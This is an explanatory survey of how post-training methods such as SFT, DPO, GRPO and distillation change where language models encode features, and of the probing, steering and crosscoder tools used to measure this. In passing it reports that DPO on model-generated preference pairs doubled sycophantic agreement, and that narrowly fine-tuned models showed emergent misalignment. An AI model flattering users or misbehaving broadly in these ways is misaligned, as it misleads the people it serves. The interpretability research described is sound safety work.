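# Post-training methods and the layers where language models encode their decisions

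## What are layers, features and post-training methods?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any text plausibly but makes a poor assistant. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, work through problems step by step or decline harmful requests. The main post-training methods are supervised fine-tuning (SFT), distillation, preference optimization and reinforcement learning (RL), and many current models have gone through more than one.

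Interpretability research studies the computation inside such networks. Because a language model is a computer program, researchers can record any of its internal states, train detectors on them, or overwrite them partway through a computation. They usually do this at one or a few layers, which are the network's successive processing blocks, and they choose those layers by experimenting on one version of the model. Further training may move the relevant information, and whether it does could depend on the post-training method.

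### How a token passes through the layers

Before the first layer, the network converts each token of the prompt into a vector, which is a list of numbers. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a technical report by Meta's Muse Glimmer team, describes a mid-sized open model with 52 layers and 6,656 numbers in each vector.

A layer consists of an attention block followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and the MLP works on each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector that it receives. Both add to it, so that the effect of a whole layer is

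h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l))

where h(l) is the vector entering layer l at one position, and f is whatever that layer computes. (Each layer has its own f, and because of attention f also depends on the vectors at earlier positions.) Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth it is simply the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix turns the vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary (202,048 of them in Muse Glimmer), and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

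Because each layer adds to the stream, information persists there unless a later layer actively removes it, as Elhage and colleagues point out. They saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this by adding the negative of what is already there. So a model might compute something at layer 12 and use it in another computation at layer 30, while a researcher could detect it anywhere from layer 12 to layer 40. All three are reasonable answers to "which layer?". To compare models of different sizes, researchers often use relative depth, the layer number divided by the total number of layers. For example, layer 26 of Muse Glimmer is at relative depth 0.5.

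Each vector inside the model has a position in the text as well as a layer. Attention carries information only from earlier positions to later ones, and the model produces its answer from the vector at the last position. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, explains that when a prompt puts a question after a passage, information from the passage has to pass through the positions of the question and the answer cue before it can affect the reply. The same layer can therefore hold different information at different positions.

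### Features as directions

Nothing in the architecture encourages any single number in the vector, such as number 512, to mean "this request is harmful". Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Most work therefore assumes that a feature is a direction in the space of possible vectors, with every coordinate contributing a little. If v is that direction, the dot product v · h measures how strongly the feature is present in h.

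The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract averages. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, does this with a public set of safe and unsafe prompts that share the same alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?" against the same question about a person):

v = mean of h over unsafe prompts − mean of h over safe prompts

Tsatsos then rescales v to length one. The reading along v doesn't depend on anything at right angles to v, so training can change a model's activations a good deal without changing the reading.

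A direction can separate two classes without affecting the model's behavior. A feature is decision-relevant only if changing it changes what the model does. The readout is how later layers turn represented information into an answer, and a model can represent information that its readout does not use. Laubrock found this in judgments of whether a human or an AI had written a text.

### The post-training methods

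Post-training methods differ in who or what writes the training text, what scores that text, and which tokens receive gradient. A token receives gradient when its probability enters the quantity that training improves. The methods are named after their algorithms, and these names only partly reveal the differences.

| Method | Who writes the text | What scores it | Which tokens receive gradient |
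|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | People or another model | Nothing further: the text is the target | Every response token |
| Offline distillation | A stronger teacher model | The teacher's tokens, or its full probabilities | Every response token |
| Preference optimization (DPO) | Usually other models, in pairs | A label for the better response | All tokens of both responses, pushed in opposite directions |
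| RL (GRPO) | The model itself | One reward per response | Every token of the response, with one shared weight |
| On-policy distillation | The model itself | The teacher's probability for each token | Every token of the response, each with its own weight |

The gradient measures how each weight in the network affects the training loss. Training calculates the loss from the last layer's output and then works backward through all the layers to get the gradient. No method in the table therefore targets particular layers, unless developers freeze part of the network. If RL and SFT do change layers at different depths, the difference is a by-product of the text and the signal, and researchers can find it only by measuring.

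SFT trains the model to imitate example responses. At each token of the example, the loss is −log π(y | s), where π is the model's probability, y is the next token in the example and s is the prompt plus the example so far. Developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss, and they can leave out parts of the example too. For Muse Glimmer, Meta's team left out of the loss any parts of the example transcripts that they judged undesirable, such as bad tool calls, even when the agent went on to reach its goal.

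Preference optimization works on pairs. Rafailov and colleagues introduced its best-known form, DPO, in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO needs no separate reward model, because it defines a reward from the model's own probabilities:

reward(y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

loss = −log σ( reward(chosen) − reward(rejected) )

Here x is the prompt, y is now a whole response, π₀ is a frozen reference copy of the model, β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to that copy, and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The gradient raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly for pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order. ORPO, a variant, drops the reference copy and adds a preference term to an ordinary SFT loss.

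Preference pairs are often made without a person choosing between two answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 of the pairs used to train Olmo 3, an open model family. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the chosen responses and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected responses, on the heuristic that the larger model's answer is better. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO, and training only on these pairs gave a higher rate than training only on pairs that a GPT model had judged.

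In RL the model writes its own training text. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gives the clearest worked case, a model called R1-Zero that went straight from base model to RL with no SFT. For each question the model samples 16 answers. A rule-based program checks each one for correctness and format and assigns a reward R. (RL with this kind of automatic checking is called RLVR, for "verifiable rewards".) The algorithm, GRPO, then compares each answer with its group:

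A = (R − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the reward is 1 or 0 and 4 of the 16 answers are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage A of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Had all 16 been right, or all wrong, every advantage would be zero and the question would supply no reward signal at all. GRPO then maximizes, averaged over the answers,

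min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) − β · KL

where ρ is the probability of the answer under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. The clip limits how much a single update can gain by moving that ratio, and the KL term penalizes drift from a reference model (lightly in R1-Zero, with β at 0.001). One number, A, covers the entire answer. A brilliant step in a failed solution gets the same push downward as the blunder that sank it.

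On-policy distillation keeps the model's own text and replaces that single number with a grade for every token. The student model writes an answer, and a teacher model computes how probable it would have found each token. In the version that Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes, the weight on each token is

A(t) = log π_teacher(t) − log π_student(t)

so tokens that the teacher finds much less likely than the student does get pushed down. The lab compares RL to playing chess with no coach, offline distillation to watching a grandmaster, and on-policy distillation to having someone grade each of your own moves. Its appeal is partly cost. According to figures from the Qwen team that the lab reproduces, on-policy distillation took a model to 74.4% on a mathematics competition, AIME 2024, for 1,800 GPU hours, where RL took it to 67.6% for 17,920.

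### What "distillation" can refer to

Distillation means training a student model to match a teacher. The term can cover at least four of the procedures used to train Muse Glimmer. During most of pretraining, the student matched the 256 highest next-token scores of a larger Meta model, Muse Spark, on ordinary text. During SFT, it imitated transcripts that Muse Spark had written. Some of those came from "prompt distillation", in which the teacher writes under special instructions that the developers delete before the student trains on the result. The student later went through on-policy distillation. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) stresses that "on-policy" specifies only whose text supplies the contexts, and that the teacher's feedback can take the form of probabilities, corrections, critiques or preferences.

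The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models matter most for research on depth because they are public and share base models with many other public checkpoints. DeepSeek-AI made them by SFT on about 800,000 samples curated with its R1 model, and *DeepSeek-R1* states that they had no RL stage. A study that uses these models to compare "distillation" with "RL" is therefore comparing SFT with RL.

A comparison of SFT and RL also compares two bodies of training text. DeepSeek-AI tested both methods on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model. More than 10,000 steps of RL brought it to 47.0% on AIME 2024, and SFT on R1's output brought it to 72.6%. The SFT model learned from the solutions of a much stronger model that had itself been trained with RL, so the gap is weak evidence about how imitation and reward differ as ways of changing a network. The same confound affects any difference between the two models'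 layers.

Finished models make it even harder to isolate the effect of one method, because their developers combine several. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). DeepSeek-R1 (not R1-Zero) was trained in alternating stages of SFT and RL. To attribute a change to one method, researchers need checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model, from before and after that stage.

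### Training on one's own text or someone else's

The source of the training text, shown in the table's second column, may matter more than the choice of loss function. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) organizes its survey of the field around this distinction. Off-policy methods train on text from outside sources, and on-policy methods train on text the current model has just written. SFT and most preference optimization are off-policy, RL is on-policy, and distillation can be either.

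*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) formalizes this idea. It defines a state as the prompt plus everything generated so far. Each model has its own distribution over states, because the tokens it generates determine which states it reaches later. SFT averages its loss over the states in a dataset, while RL and on-policy distillation average theirs over the states that the model itself visits. A solution written by a stronger model may pass through states that the student model would never reach on its own. It also never contains the student's own mistakes, so SFT on it doesn't train the student to recover from them.

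Nie tested the view on a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, with school mathematics problems as the target and two other benchmarks to measure forgetting. Gentle SFT raised the mathematics score from 0.448 to 0.512 with almost no forgetting. Deliberately harsh SFT lowered it to 0.420 and reduced the general knowledge score from 0.436 to 0.364. Nie then used that damaged model as the teacher for on-policy distillation. The student scored higher than its teacher on all three tests, with 0.466 in mathematics and 0.430 in general knowledge. A short RL run reached 0.472 in mathematics and 0.442 in general knowledge.

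The student outperformed its only teacher, which fits the claim that a teacher's bad habits lie partly in the contexts it ends up in. But the student's two forgetting scores fall between those of the base model and the teacher, so perhaps it moved less far from the base. The result also depends on the method. Nie's successful version had the teacher write short continuations from the student's contexts, which combines two rows in the table, while the version that matched only the next token collapsed to 0.040. With one small model, it is hard to separate the effect of whether the model wrote its own training text from the effect of how strongly each run trained it.

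The state view gives a reason to expect post-training methods to differ in depth. Zhao and colleagues suggest that off-policy text is well suited to making previously very unlikely behaviour reachable, whereas on-policy RL often redistributes probability among things the model could already do. New behaviour might require more internal change than this redistribution does. However, neither work includes an analysis of the network's internals, and the survey notes that SFT sometimes only adjusts style and that RL sometimes makes new behaviour reachable.

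### Tools for reading and changing layers

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts some property from the activations at one layer. Its score is w · h + b, where h is the activation vector and the weights w and offset b are fitted to labelled examples. Researchers often report its AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A probe shows only correlation, so a high AUC means that a linear classifier can predict the property from the activations, not that the model uses that information.

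Steering tests for cause. The researcher takes a direction, typically the difference of means from above, and adds a multiple of it to the residual stream while the model runs:

h(l) → h(l) + α · v

If steering along a direction at one layer changes the model's behaviour, later layers respond to that direction, though they may not respond as expected. Laubrock cites work by Torop and colleagues in which steering along a direction that identifies a concept could promote the opposite behaviour.

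The logit lens applies the model's output head directly to a middle layer, skipping the layers after it, to show which token the model would predict at that point. It computes softmax(U · h(l)), where U is the unembedding matrix (in practice, after the model's final normalization step). The method works to the extent that successive layers refine the same prediction. *gears level mental models of transformer interpretability*, an Alignment Forum post, presents what it calls weak evidence for this from about 200 examples in GPT-2, a small early model. A single direction accounted for roughly 88% of the variation across layers, and converting that direction to a token gave the model's final prediction about 77% of the time. Like a probe, the logit lens provides correlational evidence.

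Activation patching stores the activations from one run and inserts them into another at a chosen layer and position. If the second run's answer shifts towards the first's, the inserted activations carried something that causes the answer. The two runs can use different prompts, or the same prompt in two checkpoints, such as a base model and its SFT version.

Model stitching runs layers 1 to k of one checkpoint and feeds their output into layers k+1 onwards of another. Varying k shows which layers' weights produce a change in behaviour. Like patching, stitching provides causal evidence, but about weights rather than activations.

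A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds features without labels. It approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

with most of the strengths a at zero for any given input. A crosscoder learns one such dictionary for two models at once, sharing the strengths but keeping separate directions d for each model. If an entry's direction has almost no length in the base model and a substantial one in the post-trained model, training probably added that feature. Comparing a model's internals before and after training in this way is known as model diffing. SAEs and crosscoders describe activations, so they give correlational evidence until someone changes a feature's strength and reruns the model.

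### Why depth matters in practice

Monitors and interventions apply to particular layers. A probe for harmful requests in Muse Glimmer would have 6,656 weights, one for each number in the residual stream at one of the model's 52 layers. A steering vector has the same form. Neither is meaningful apart from the layer it was built for.

Each of the four base models that Tsatsos studied had at least two successors within months, an instruction-tuned chat model and a distilled reasoning model. An auditor may be able to reuse an existing probe unchanged on a successor (a frozen probe). Otherwise, for each release, the auditor must collect labelled prompts, extract activations and train a new probe on the successor (a refit probe).

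Which remedy works depends on what post-training changed. If the feature is now clearest at a different layer, the probe has to be moved there. If the feature stayed at its layer but now points in a different direction, refitting the probe at that layer is enough. Post-training may also leave the feature unchanged but alter how later layers use it. The old probe then still reads the feature accurately, but the feature no longer affects behaviour in the same way, and neither moving nor refitting the probe fixes that.

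## What would count as a feature moving to another layer?

Suppose a probe for harmful requests works best at layer 14 of a base model and at layer 20 of its chat version. Post-training may have moved the feature six layers later, but several other changes inside the network could produce the same result, and so could measurement noise.

### Four meanings of "moved"

A claim that a feature moved can refer to a change in the layer where a probe reads it best, the layer where steering works best, the feature's direction, or the parts of the network that write and use it, and each of these changes needs its own test.

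| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The best layer for reading the feature changes | Refit a probe at every layer of both checkpoints and compare the two curves |
| The best layer for steering changes | Steer at every layer of both checkpoints and compare the effects on behaviour |
| The direction rotates at the same depth | At one layer, measure the angle between the two checkpoints' directions, and compare a frozen probe with a refit one |
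| Different components write or read the feature | Patch activations between checkpoints, or stitch their layers together |

The logit lens can stand in for refit probes when the feature corresponds to a particular output word.

It is easy to mistake a feature's rotation within a layer for a move to another layer. If the feature's direction turns by 60 degrees and nothing else changes, a frozen probe picks up only half of the original signal, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. An auditor who doesn't refit the probe might conclude that the feature had left the layer.

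Probes can miss a change in which layers write or use a feature. Layer 12 might write the feature in the base model and layer 9 in the tuned one, while a probe at layer 14 gives the same reading in both. The tuned model might also start using the feature at layer 25 instead of layer 20, which only an intervention can detect.

The result of an intervention depends on which behaviour the researcher measures. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes an experiment that swapped the whole activation vector at layer 20 between runs of Qwen3.5-4B, a small reasoning model. The swap often changed which candidate answer the model mentioned next in its reasoning, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap.

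### The best layer can jump when almost nothing has changed

A common way to summarize a set of probes is to name the best layer. This works if the curve has a sharp peak, but probe curves are often flat, because information in the residual stream tends to stay there. Here is an invented example for a model with 32 layers:

| Layer | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, base model (invented) | 0.861 | 0.949 | **0.951** | 0.950 | 0.948 | 0.946 |
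| AUC, tuned model (invented) | 0.860 | 0.946 | 0.948 | 0.949 | **0.951** | 0.947 |

The best layer moves from 16 to 24, or from relative depth 0.5 to 0.75, but no score changes by more than 0.003. With 500 test examples in each class, the standard error of an AUC near 0.95 is about 0.007, so either peak could easily fall at a different layer in a rerun with new examples.

Real curves can be just as flat. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) fitted probes at ten depths in three instruction-tuned models, for truthfulness, sentiment and whether the model could answer a factual question. From three-eighths of the way through the network onwards, no curve varied by more than 0.04. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probe for unanswerable questions scored highest at layer 28, with 0.921, but it scored 0.915 at layer 14, almost half the network earlier, and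 the confidence intervals for the two scores overlap.

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports the extreme case. A probe that separated two tasks in Chameleon-7B scored 1.000 at all 32 layers because the tasks used different vocabularies. Its scores therefore could not identify layer 5, where interventions had their largest effect.

It is safer to compare whole curves or report every layer within one standard error of the best. Another option is to report the first layer that reaches 95% of the peak, which is layer 12 for both of the invented models. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the three layers where probe accuracy rises fastest, because a chance spike at one layer can determine the maximum.

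### Reading and steering can peak at different layers

Researchers often steer a model at the layer where a probe performs best. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, tested this practice for emotion in three omni-modal models, which take text, audio and images as input. At each layer, they trained a linear probe on samples of five emotions and built a steering vector from the difference between the mean activations for an emotion and for neutral samples. They scaled this vector to a fixed fraction of the activation's length and added it to the activation. A separate classifier scored the emotion in the model's text output.

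| Model | Layers | Best probing layer (relative depth) | Best steering layer (relative depth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) |

Layer numbering starts at 0, so layer 27 is the last layer of the Qwen model. Across the three models, the best steering layer stayed within relative depth 0.48 to 0.74, while the best probing layer ranged from 0.29 to 1.00. Wang and colleagues call the steering band "an architectural invariant". Three models are too few to support that claim, because three depths picked at random would fall within an equally narrow span about one time in six. Steering MiniCPM towards joy at four layers at once also had no detectable effect, so the steering peak for that model may be noise.

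The study's headline 26-fold gap in Qwen also needs care, because it compares steering at four layers with steering at one. Steering towards joy at four layers together raised the classifier's joy score by 0.55, while steering at layer 27 raised it by 0.02. Steering at layer 18 alone raised it by 0.15, about seven times the effect at layer 27. Qwen's probe curve is also fairly flat at the end. It reaches 95% of its peak at layer 20, where steering worked best, so by that measure probing and steering point to the same layer. The finding that the last layer was best for probing and close to useless for steering is more solid.

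The residual stream makes this unsurprising. A late layer still holds what earlier layers wrote, so a probe can read it there. A steering vector affects the output only through whatever comes after it, and after the last layer that is just the output head. Using the logit lens, Wang and colleagues found that the word for the target emotion first entered Qwen's top 50 candidates at layer 23, in the median case. Steering worked best a few layers earlier, when the model had represented the emotion but not yet settled on a word. They turned this into a formula:

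steering effect at layer l ∝ max(0, probe accuracy at l − θ) × max(0, layers remaining after l − τ)

With θ and τ fitted separately for each model, the formula predicts the right peak layer for Qwen but is off by one layer for Phi-4 and nine for MiniCPM. Two adjustable numbers per model are a lot for predicting one peak, so I would treat the formula as a description of the idea rather than evidence for it.

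The best direction for reading a feature can also differ from the best direction for steering it, even at the same layer. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (c + n, n), where c is the feature and n is unrelated noise. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which recovers c exactly, so its direction is (1, −1). But the feature changes only the first number, so the difference of class means points along (1, 0). Steering along (1, −1) would change the second number just as much as the first, even though the second is unrelated to the feature.

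Sadeghi and Becker measured this with a series of directions that runs between the two extremes:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference of means, Σ describes how activations vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects heavily for that variation, and a very large λ gives back Δμ. To compare directions fairly, Sadeghi and Becker measured their steering effects at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. The best probes had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for Δμ, but the directions that steered best were much closer to Δμ. For truthfulness, the best probe direction steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as Δμ. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for conflicting instructions. The direction that best separated the classes reached a steering score of 0.156, while an average of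 four separately trained probes reached 0.530.

The depth sweep by Sadeghi and Becker is evidence against a single band of layers being best for steering every feature. In Llama, steering for truthfulness was strongest at layer 10 of 32 and had almost no effect by layer 28. Steering for sentiment grew stronger until layer 16 and stayed roughly level through layer 28. The side effects they allowed differed from layer to layer, so the curves are only roughly comparable across depths. Also, the sentiment test measured the odds of positive versus negative words, which steering near the output might shift directly.

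There is good evidence on the other side. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, ranked layers by how well the two classes separate along the steering vector:

d′ = |difference between the class means| / √(average variance within the classes)

The tests covered five behaviours, such as sycophancy, in three models. On multiple-choice questions, steering at the top-ranked layer recovered a median of 83% of the improvement available at the best of 22 layers. Trying the top three layers recovered 97%. This is compatible with the other results, because d′ measures separation along the steering vector, whereas an ordinary probe can use any direction. Some results were well below the median. For hallucination in Gemma-2-9B-IT, steering at the top-ranked layer raised accuracy from 0.32 to 0.72, compared with 0.96 at the best layer.

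Results from other kinds of model are just as mixed. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) reports that probe accuracy predicted the better steering layers for a speaker's age in one speech model, but was unrelated to the better steering layers for gender in another. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) compares two language models that generate text by diffusion, refining a whole passage over several steps. Probing and steering worked best at the same layers in one model but at different layers in the other, which the paper attributes to the models' training objectives. If that is right, post-training could shift the best steering layer without changing the probe curve, and a study that fits only probes would miss the shift.

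### Late layers differ more even when training changes every layer equally

Another common measurement is the distance between two models' activations at each layer. It usually grows with depth, which makes it tempting to conclude that training mostly changed the late layers. A toy example shows the problem. Suppose training changes every layer's output by a vector of length 0.01. The residual stream adds these changes up, so after n layers the difference e between the models satisfies

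|e|² = sum of |eᵢ|² + 2 × sum of eᵢ · eⱼ over all pairs of layers

where eᵢ is the change at layer i. If all the changes point the same way, the difference is 0.06 after 6 layers and 0.27 after 27. If they point in random directions, the dot products are close to zero and the difference grows with the square root of n, to about 0.024 after 6 layers and 0.052 after 27. Either way, the later layer differs more, although training changed every layer by the same amount.

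The example leaves out the fact that each layer also responds to changes in its input. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, separates the two effects. Let F and F′ be a layer before and after training, h its original input and e the difference that arrives from earlier layers. The difference that leaves the layer is exactly

[F′(h) − F(h)] + [F′(h + e) − F′(h)]

The left bracket is the difference that the layer's own new weights create, and the right bracket is what the layer does with the difference it received.

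Wu trained the 48-layer model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on word inflection in seven languages, changing only entries in a large lookup table that feeds into layer 2. Wu froze the rest of the network, so almost every layer's own contribution was zero. On mathematics problems, the tuned model's activations differed from the original's by 0% at layer 1, 4% at layer 12, 9% at layer 24, 35% at layer 36 and 36% at layer 48. Most of the difference appeared in the last third of the network, where no weight had changed.

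Differences can shrink with depth as well. Wu also trained the model using LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the weights, in this case in every layer. When Wu trained one set of these matrices on all seven tasks in turn, the difference peaked at 139% at layer 36 and fell to 100% by layer 48.

Real networks probably match neither version of the toy example. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, examined 16 language models and found that, in 15 of them, the residual stream stayed more similar across layers than it would if each layer added something unrelated. They traced most of this to correlations between what the layers add. They studied layers within each model, not the changes that training makes, but their results are a reason to doubt that those changes are independent. Researchers can find out which weights matter by giving both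 versions of a layer the same input, or by stitching the two models together.

### Features that only look new

Crosscoders seem to offer more direct evidence, because they can pick out features whose direction has almost no length in the base model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the crosscoder's own training can produce this pattern. The original design keeps the number of active features low with an L1 penalty:

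penalty = sum over features of a · (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_tuned‖)

where a is the feature's strength on an input and the two d's are its directions in the two models.

The penalty can erase a feature that is only weaker in the base model, an error that Minder and colleagues call Complete Shrinkage. In a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a is fixed at 1 and s is the feature's true size in one model. If the crosscoder's length d minimizes (s − d)² + 0.4d, then d is s − 0.2, or zero when s is below 0.2. A feature of size 1 in the tuned model and 0.15 in the base model therefore gets lengths of 0.8 and 0, so it looks new even though training only made it stronger.

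The other error, Latent Decoupling, splits one feature into two dictionary entries, one for each model. The penalty is a · (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_tuned‖) whether the crosscoder uses one shared entry or two separate ones, so it does not favor the shared entry. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly model-specific entries that pointed in the same direction.

To detect both errors, they calculated what multiple of each "chat-only" feature best fits the base model's activations, and divided it by the multiple that best fits the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. They compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version at layer 13. Of the 3,176 features that the L1 crosscoder labelled chat-only, most failed versions of this test.

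Their remedy was BatchTopK training, which drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features across each batch of inputs. Without the penalty, nothing pushes short directions to zero, and splitting a feature in two uses up two of the limited places. Most of the chat-only features now passed. Minder and colleagues also added features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Adding the half ranked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions early in a response, compared with 6% for the other half. With the L1 crosscoder, ranking features by length did not identify the important ones.

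Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their BatchTopK crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now fires on different inputs. A crosscoder trained at one layer can also make a feature look new when it has only moved to another layer. If the base model computes a feature at layer 15 and the tuned model computes it at layer 12, a crosscoder at layer 13 would show it as new.

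Crosscoders can also miss real changes, because their training favors features the two models share. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved part of the dictionary for features exclusive to each model. On synthetic data where the exclusive features were known, this recovered more of them but usually produced more false positives.

The problem is worst after narrow fine-tuning, such as training a model only on bad medical advice, because the internal changes are small. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a loss for the difference itself:

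‖(h_tuned − h_base) − (W_tuned − W_base) z‖²

The W's contain the feature directions for each model, and z contains the feature strengths with all shared features set to zero, so only the non-shared features can explain the difference. The training data also included responses written by each model, which makes small differences easier to detect. Kassem and colleagues tested the method on 10 narrowly fine-tuned models and found features that affected the trained behaviour in all 10. The corresponding number for a crosscoder with designated shared features was 6.

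In a check for false alarms, the method found no model-specific features when run on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. This is an easy test, because identical copies have no differences to misinterpret. Two models fine-tuned on different harmless data would be a harder test.

Some of the recovered features were not new to the network. Several of the 10 models showed emergent misalignment, meaning narrow training on harmful advice had made them misbehave more broadly. When Kassem and colleagues steered the original models along the recovered direction, those models misbehaved too. Their later layers could already respond to the direction before fine-tuning, although ordinary prompts did not trigger that response.

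## Where in the network does reinforcement learning make its changes?

Most studies of the internals of RL-trained models report the largest changes in the later layers. Much of this evidence comes from comparing activations, and small changes at every layer can add up to a large difference in activations near the output. Results from experiments that swap, freeze or bypass layers are less clear.

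### Features drift most near the output

Comparing features across checkpoints is awkward, because two separately trained SAEs number their features arbitrarily. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, got around this with a method called Fixed-SAE Track. They pooled activations from the starting model and all its RL checkpoints, trained one SAE on the pool, and froze it. Each feature then keeps the same direction throughout training, and its drift is

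drift = mean strength at the last checkpoint − mean strength in the starting model

They applied this to 13 checkpoints, 50 steps apart, from a GRPO run that trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics. The model has 28 layers, and each layer they studied got its own SAE. At layer 27 the SAE had 12,288 features, of which 32 were active at a time. The features drifted gradually, and only about ten of them changed substantially. The largest drift grew with depth:

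| Layer | 6 | 13 | 20 | 24 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest drift of any feature | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.032 | 0.060 |

The features that RL strengthened at layer 27 mostly respond to formatting, including the marks around formulas, paragraph breaks, and the start of a new reasoning step. Others respond to arithmetic operators. The features it weakened respond to the objects and units in a problem and to connecting text.

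Du and colleagues tested whether these features matter by adding the strengthened directions to the starting model's residual stream at layer 27. They graded the answers both strictly, requiring a correct answer inside the tags that RL rewarded, and leniently, accepting a correct answer in any format.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers with the rewarded tags |
|---|---|---|---|
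| Starting model | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Starting model, steered | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| After RL | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

These scores are consistent with a test of about 120 problems, on which the steered model would have gotten 23 right under strict grading, the RL model 21 and the starting model 6. The differences in lenient accuracy are within the margin of error. Steering in random directions did not have the same effect, and doubling the steering strength left almost no correct answers. So steering at layer 27 is enough to reproduce the main effect of this RL run, which was to make the model put its answers where the grader would find them. All the steering tests used layer 27, so they can't show whether an earlier layer would have worked as well.

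Another 2,000 training steps at a constant learning rate improved more than the format, raising lenient accuracy from 0.300 to 0.408. Du and colleagues also found a small set of features that the RL model needs for arithmetic. Removing them lowered its lenient accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 0.358 to 0.242. Removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by at most 0.008. But strengthening the arithmetic features in the starting model raised accuracy by only 0.06, compared with about 0.34 from RL. These features stay active throughout a solution in the RL model but fade in the starting model. Keeping them active apparently takes more than a fixed direction at one late layer.

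### Late drift without late weight changes

The largest drift grew 4.6-fold between layers 6 and 27. Equal changes at every layer, all in the same direction, would add up to 4.5-fold growth, so the endpoints alone can't rule out accumulation. The drift between them fits that explanation less well. Equal changes would have raised it steadily to about 0.043 at layer 20, but it measured only 0.017 there, then more than tripled over the next seven layers.

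That late jump could mean that RL changed the late weights most. It could also mean that the late layers amplified a difference from earlier layers, as happened in Wu's lookup-table experiment, where the late weights were frozen.

Du and colleagues report another case in which features shifted without any change to the weights. When they put worked examples into the starting model's prompt, the resulting shifts in feature strength correlated at 0.46 with the drift from RL, and accuracy on GSM8K rose from 0.396 to 0.748, close to the RL model's 0.760.

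Du and colleagues measured drift at the last token of the prompt. The model uses the final vector at that position to predict the first token of its reply, so some of the drift at layer 27, near the output, may just be a change in how the model opens its answers.

The trend across layers is more trustworthy than the sizes of the drifts. At layer 27, the SAE leaves about 52% of the variation in the activations unexplained, so it could miss drift there. The paper also lists drifts of up to 0.81 for individual features, which can't be on the same scale as a maximum of 0.060.

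He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Audio-DeepThinker*, measured activations and weights in the same model, and the two did not match. They used two rounds of RL, with no SFT on reasoning examples, to teach a 48-layer audio-language model called Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B-Instruct to reason before answering. It is a mixture-of-experts model: each layer contains 128 small MLPs, called experts, and a gate that chooses which of them process each token. After the first round, the comparison with the starting model looked like this:

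| Relative to the starting model | Early layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Activations (cosine distance) | 0.025 at layer 4 | 0.061 at layer 47 |
| Expert weights (relative change) | 0.0011 at layer 0 | 0.0006 from layer 45 |
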